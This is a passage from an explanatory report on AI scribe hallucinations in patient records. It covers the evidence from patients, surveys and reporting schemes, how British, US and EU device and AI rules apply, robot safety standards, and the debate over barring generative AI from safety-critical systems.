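Audits only count errors in drafts, so evidence of what happens after an error enters a patient's record comes from patients who read their own letters, from surveys and from reporting schemes. These sources can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but they rarely show how common those harms are. Reporting also depends on the law, which requires manufacturers of medical devices to report serious harm but often does not require this of other software makers.

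### Errors that patients found

An Australian patient, Rebecca Green, agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe. After kidney stone surgery in March, she read the urologist's letter to her family doctor. The letter stated that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken, and suggested that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Gefen reports the case in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (2026), drawing on an account by the Australian broadcaster ABC.

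The letter used the false statement to explain a real symptom, so another doctor might have stopped looking for the true cause. Green was also receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a reference to illegal drugs would damage her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She could not establish how the mention of mushrooms had got into it, but thought the error came from dictation or transcription. A misheard word is therefore as possible as an invention by the language model, and only the recording, the transcript and the first draft could show which occurred.

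Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, collected similar stories. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes a patient who noticed a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary because she was a healthcare professional. Another patient, who has a communication disability, found that the notes did not match what they had meant to say. A third thought a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

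Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, lists four more errors from the watchdog's warning, which the Guardian had reported:

- A test result read "null demyelination", but the scribe dropped "null". The patient was told of nerve damage of the kind that underlies multiple sclerosis.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name.
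- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

The Prozac entry is a clear hallucination, and the missing instruction is an omission. The other two may have begun as speech-recognition errors, but the resulting notes were just as false. The errors that reached patients had passed any check the clinicians made, so these accounts show that review sometimes fails, though not how often. An audit of unedited drafts cannot detect such failures.

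### What the surveys measured

Healthwatch's 44 stories came from people who chose to send them in. Healthwatch also commissioned a nationally representative poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, which measured opinions, not errors. In the poll, 38% supported the NHS's plans to introduce scribes and 37% opposed them. 69% would feel more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the output.

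The poll also helps explain why patients may report few errors. Of the 2,795 people who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably involved no scribe, but a patient who does not know that one was used has no reason to blame it for a mistake in the notes. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

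Of the 75 participants in Kim and colleagues' survey in late 2024, only 23 were physicians, while 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts. The 70 who gave complete answers are usually described as clinicians, 91.8% of whom had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% of whom thought these could harm patients. Participants most often encountered hallucinations in literature reviews (38 mentions), compared with 15 for diagnosis and 4 for summaries of patients' records.

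Fifty-nine respondents rated the impact of the hallucinations they had encountered, and 50 of them (84.7%) rated it above "no impact", which is probably where the figure comes from. Of those 50, 22 rated the impact as low, 21 as moderate, and only 7 as high or very high. It is also unclear how many respondents had encountered hallucinations, because the detailed results give 37, about half of the respondents, but 59 rated the impact.

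The 84.7% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 92%, but that interval covers only sampling error, not bias from who chose to answer. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 clinicians, of whom 300 have encountered a hallucination. If 15% of those 300 reply but only 3% of the other 700 do, the researchers will receive 45 replies from the first group and 21 from the second. They will estimate that 68% of clinicians have encountered hallucinations, when the true figure is 30%. Surveying more clinicians at the same response rates would narrow the interval but leave the estimate at about 68%.

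A survey of British general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025 is more useful for judging scribes because it asked people who used them. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports that 141 of 1,003 respondents used a scribe. Of these users, 45 (32%) found errors often or always, including 20 (14%) who found errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 78 (55%) thought the scribe's notes were better than their standard ones. A scribe's note may contain more errors than a doctor would like and still be more complete than one typed in a hurry. However, "often" is an impression and doesn't give an error rate, because a GP who sees one error a day might call that often whether the scribe wrote 10 notes that day or 40.

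### Reports without a denominator

To calculate an error rate, researchers need the number of errors and the number of notes. Reporting schemes normally supply only a count of the errors that somebody noticed, recognised as AI errors and took the time to report.

Britain's Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), collects reports of problems with medicines and medical devices. It received only five reports about ambient voice products, the NHS's term for AI scribes, in a 12-month period ending in May, according to Health Service Journal figures relayed by the charity Patient Safety Learning. The reports concerned incorrect information, problems with saving files and patients' consent. Experts told the journal that many providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it.

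If scribes wrote a million notes in that time, five reports could mean that there were five serious errors and staff reported them all, or that there were 5,000 and staff reported one in a thousand. The count is therefore no reason for reassurance or alarm. A rise in reports would be just as hard to interpret, because it could result from more errors, more scribes or a campaign to inform doctors about the scheme.

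England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) describes a new investigation in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*. According to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026), the investigators found that adoption was accelerating before anyone fully understood the safety implications. They also saw signs that routes for reporting AI incidents "are not yet mature enough" to give confidence that emerging risks will be found.

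Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reports that healthcare providers can now report AI-related risks through the network run by ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation in the United States. The network could pick up errors from tools that fall outside device law. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of times each tool was used, which suppliers could provide from their own records.

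Individual reports are most useful for identifying faults to look for. After the "null demyelination" case, a hospital could search its notes for test results that had lost a negative word, and calculate how often this happened among the results it checked.

### Which products count as medical devices

In the three main Western jurisdictions, whether software is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. The same language model can therefore have a different legal status in a chatbot than in a diagnostic product.

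In the United States, a device is broadly a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Kim and colleagues explain that AI systems that meet this definition must go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by a route that depends on their risk. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software from the definition. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if it meets conditions that include letting them review the basis for the advice themselves. An AI scribe generally falls outside device law if it only drafts notes, but not if it also interprets scans.

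The European Union's Medical Device Regulation places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. EU guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches data. A scribe that rewrites a conversation does more than this, so its status is arguably less clear than in the United States.

Device status also determines who has to report harm. American manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred, generally within 30 days. European manufacturers must report most serious incidents within 15 days. British manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA, while clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. If an AI scribe is not a device, its maker has none of these duties, and errors like the one in Green's letter may appear only in a complaint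 or a newspaper.

### Where Britain draws the line for scribes

MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) contains the clearest official rules on scribes. The table summarises most of the guidance's nine examples.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named in the conversation | No |
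| Drafts a discharge letter from the record and the conversation, for review | No |
| Summarises a consultation, but the maker advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
| Offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes, even with a disclaimer |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

The guidance treats hallucination as a known hazard of generative AI. It tells manufacturers to reduce the risk through design first, then through other protective measures, and to treat warnings as the weakest option. But it states that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new intended purpose. An AI scribe intended only to write summaries therefore remains unregulated if it invents a diagnosis, although it would be a medical device if the manufacturer had intended it to diagnose.

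There is a reasonable case for this approach. Testing every documentation tool as a medical device would be slow and expensive, and word processors are not regulated as devices even though a secretary can mistype a dose in one. Unlike a word processor, however, a documentation tool that uses a foundation model can add a drug that nobody mentioned.

BMJ Group's *AI scribes* describes dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who argue that the rules rely on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that regulators could treat similar tools differently because of how companies market them rather than how they work. The MHRA's own examples confirm this, since two scribes with identical functions are classified differently when one is advertised more boldly.

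All the examples of unregulated scribes are based on the assumption that a clinician will review the output. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument for leaving scribes unregulated, because doctors in the paediatric emergency trial missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A product's legal status could reasonably depend on evidence that reviewers catch its errors, as well as on the manufacturer's claim that clinicians will review its output.

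The rules may change. In September, an independent commission set up to advise the government published its proposals in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Its call for evidence had drawn 761 responses, and the main criticism was that the framework was designed for static devices, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm summary. HTN reports that the commission recommends more transparency about the use of AI in care and better communication of safety concerns to patients and professionals. The government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), describes the aim as giving patients faster access to advances in AI, with proportionate safeguards.

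The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), but this did not in itself make any scribe a medical device.

### Repeatability, updates and human oversight

Rules for AI products deal with accuracy and supervision more directly than with variation between runs. The table compares four sets of requirements.

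| Rule or guidance | Consistency | Changes after release | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | A January 2025 draft covers repeatability and reproducibility | The FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance | Principles shared with Britain and Canada stress how well the person and the AI perform together |
| MHRA guidance on scribes | Products should behave consistently with their stated purpose | Makers should reassess whether device law applies with every change | Clinicians review the output in every example of an unregulated scribe |
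| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Accuracy and robustness must stay consistent throughout the system's life | A substantial change requires a new assessment, unless the maker planned it in the original one | People must be able to override or stop the system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines must stay within their defined task and range of movement | Machines must keep a log of safety software versions for five years | A supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely |

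None of these requires a system to give the same output for the same input each time. A product could meet an accuracy target whether its errors repeat or vary randomly between runs, although a hospital would need different safeguards for each. The FDA draft comes closest to separating the two cases, but it is guidance, not law.

The FDA can approve changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, the tests each new version must pass and the possible effects on patients. Once the agency agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works well when the manufacturer controls the model, but a company that builds on another firm's language model may not know when that model will change. The company would have to secure a fixed version by contract or test continually for differences.

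In the EU, the AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of a machine that needs outside assessment. An AI scribe that is not a medical device would not be high-risk on this ground. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies the requirements for high-risk AI of this kind from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will apply to machines such as robots that carry supplies around a ward, which are usually not medical devices. It requires machines with software-based safety systems to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, which would help investigators reconstruct an accident.

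Robot safety standards account for possible failure of the main controller. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Both address hazards such as crushing and collision, and protective functions such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force. The engineer has to show that these functions are reliable, whatever program chooses the robot's movements.

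"Repeatability" has a narrower meaning in robot engineering. Under another standard, ISO 9283, testers send an arm to the same position many times and measure how closely the stopping points agree. The test does not measure whether the model controlling the arm gives the same command each time, so an arm that returns to within a tenth of a millimetre could still be run by a VLA that directs it to a different object on each attempt.

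### Finding incidents with robots

Injuries caused by robots that run on foundation models are hard to find in public records. American employers must report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within 8 hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. The reports describe the injury and the event, but have no field for the kind of software that controlled the machine. A researcher who finds "robot arm struck employee" cannot tell whether a fixed program or a vision-language-action model controlled the arm. The reporting requirement also excludes injuries to people using a robot at home.

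The absence of identified cases is therefore weak evidence that these robots are safe. It is also partly because few of them work near the public. Regulators could make future cases easier to identify by adding fields for the model's name and version to accident forms.

Crashes involving self-driving cars are better documented because American rules require companies to report them. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) describes a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco in March 2023. The car's sensors had picked up the bus, but its software failed to identify it correctly and in effect filtered out the rear section. Such missed detections account for about 10% of the crashes in the federal data.

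Cummings estimates that about twice as many crashes follow the opposite error, in which the car detects an object that is not there, brakes hard and is hit from behind. This error resembles the planner's nonexistent dishwasher, since in both cases the machine acts on something absent from the scene. But these cars generally relied on other kinds of neural network, so their crashes do not measure the risk from generative models. The percentages are shares of crashes, not journeys, so they do not show how often a car brakes for nothing.

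### Whether to bar generative AI from dangerous systems

Cummings argues that governments should prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon, and extends the argument to every safety-critical system. She wants the moratorium to last until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have access to realistic test sites. Her reasoning has several steps:

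- Dangerous systems must handle uncertainty, such as a truck that looks like a tank, and generative models add errors of their own.
- Nobody can yet predict when a hallucination will occur, so engineers cannot design around it.
- Human supervisors are a poor safeguard when time is short. False information overloads them, and they may start to accept whatever the system recommends.
- Earlier technologies had longer to mature. Military drones went through 30 years of development before their first deployment, whereas generative AI reached the market in six years with no military testing.

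Some of Cummings's evidence is weak or dated. She cites GPT-4's success in only about 12% of planning attempts, but much stronger models have since replaced it. She also states that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, which is false, as the 1,000 identical responses from batch-invariant software show. Her central claim does not depend on either point, because a model that fails rarely and repeatably can still kill someone if nobody knows which situations trigger the failure.

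The proposal's breadth is a bigger problem. Cummings defines a safety-critical system as one that can directly or indirectly cause injury or death. That would include an AI scribe, because a false allergy in a record can lead to the wrong antibiotic. A ban that covered both discharge letters and missiles would rule out many useful tools whose errors people have time to correct.

She also raises the main objection to her own view, that a complete ban could prevent the learning needed to lift it. Developers discovered how often self-driving cars brake for imaginary objects only after the cars were on real roads, and simulation alone would probably never have exposed every fault. She therefore proposes a national research programme on predicting hallucinations, and physical test ranges for exposing machines to rare situations under controlled conditions.

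The alternative to a ban is bounded use, in which a generative model may propose actions but a separate system limits what can happen. Robot standards already follow this logic, as does the MHRA's preference for safe design over warnings. Suppose a model issues a dangerous command in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a safeguard misses 1% of those commands. If the failures are independent, a dangerous movement occurs once in 100,000 tasks. But suppose the model and the safeguard share a camera, and a blocked view causes half of the dangerous commands and also prevents the safeguard from detecting them. The rate is then about 1 in 2,000. The case for bounded use therefore depends on how independent the safeguard is of the model, which developers have to test.

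It also depends on whether the machine has a safe state. An arm sorting supplies can stop at any moment, but a robot lifting a patient cannot simply switch off, and a supervisor who spots a mistake after a weapon has fired cannot undo it. Cummings's argument is strongest for systems like the last two, whose errors are irreversible and happen too fast for anyone to intervene.

Regulators could also bar particular uses instead of whole classes of machine. For example, Granstedt and colleagues advise against using generative models to create a CT image from a PET scan. The two scanners measure different physical properties, so the PET scan does not contain enough information to determine the CT image, and the model has to invent the rest. Regulators could apply this rule without predicting when a hallucination will happen, because the missing information guarantees that some will.
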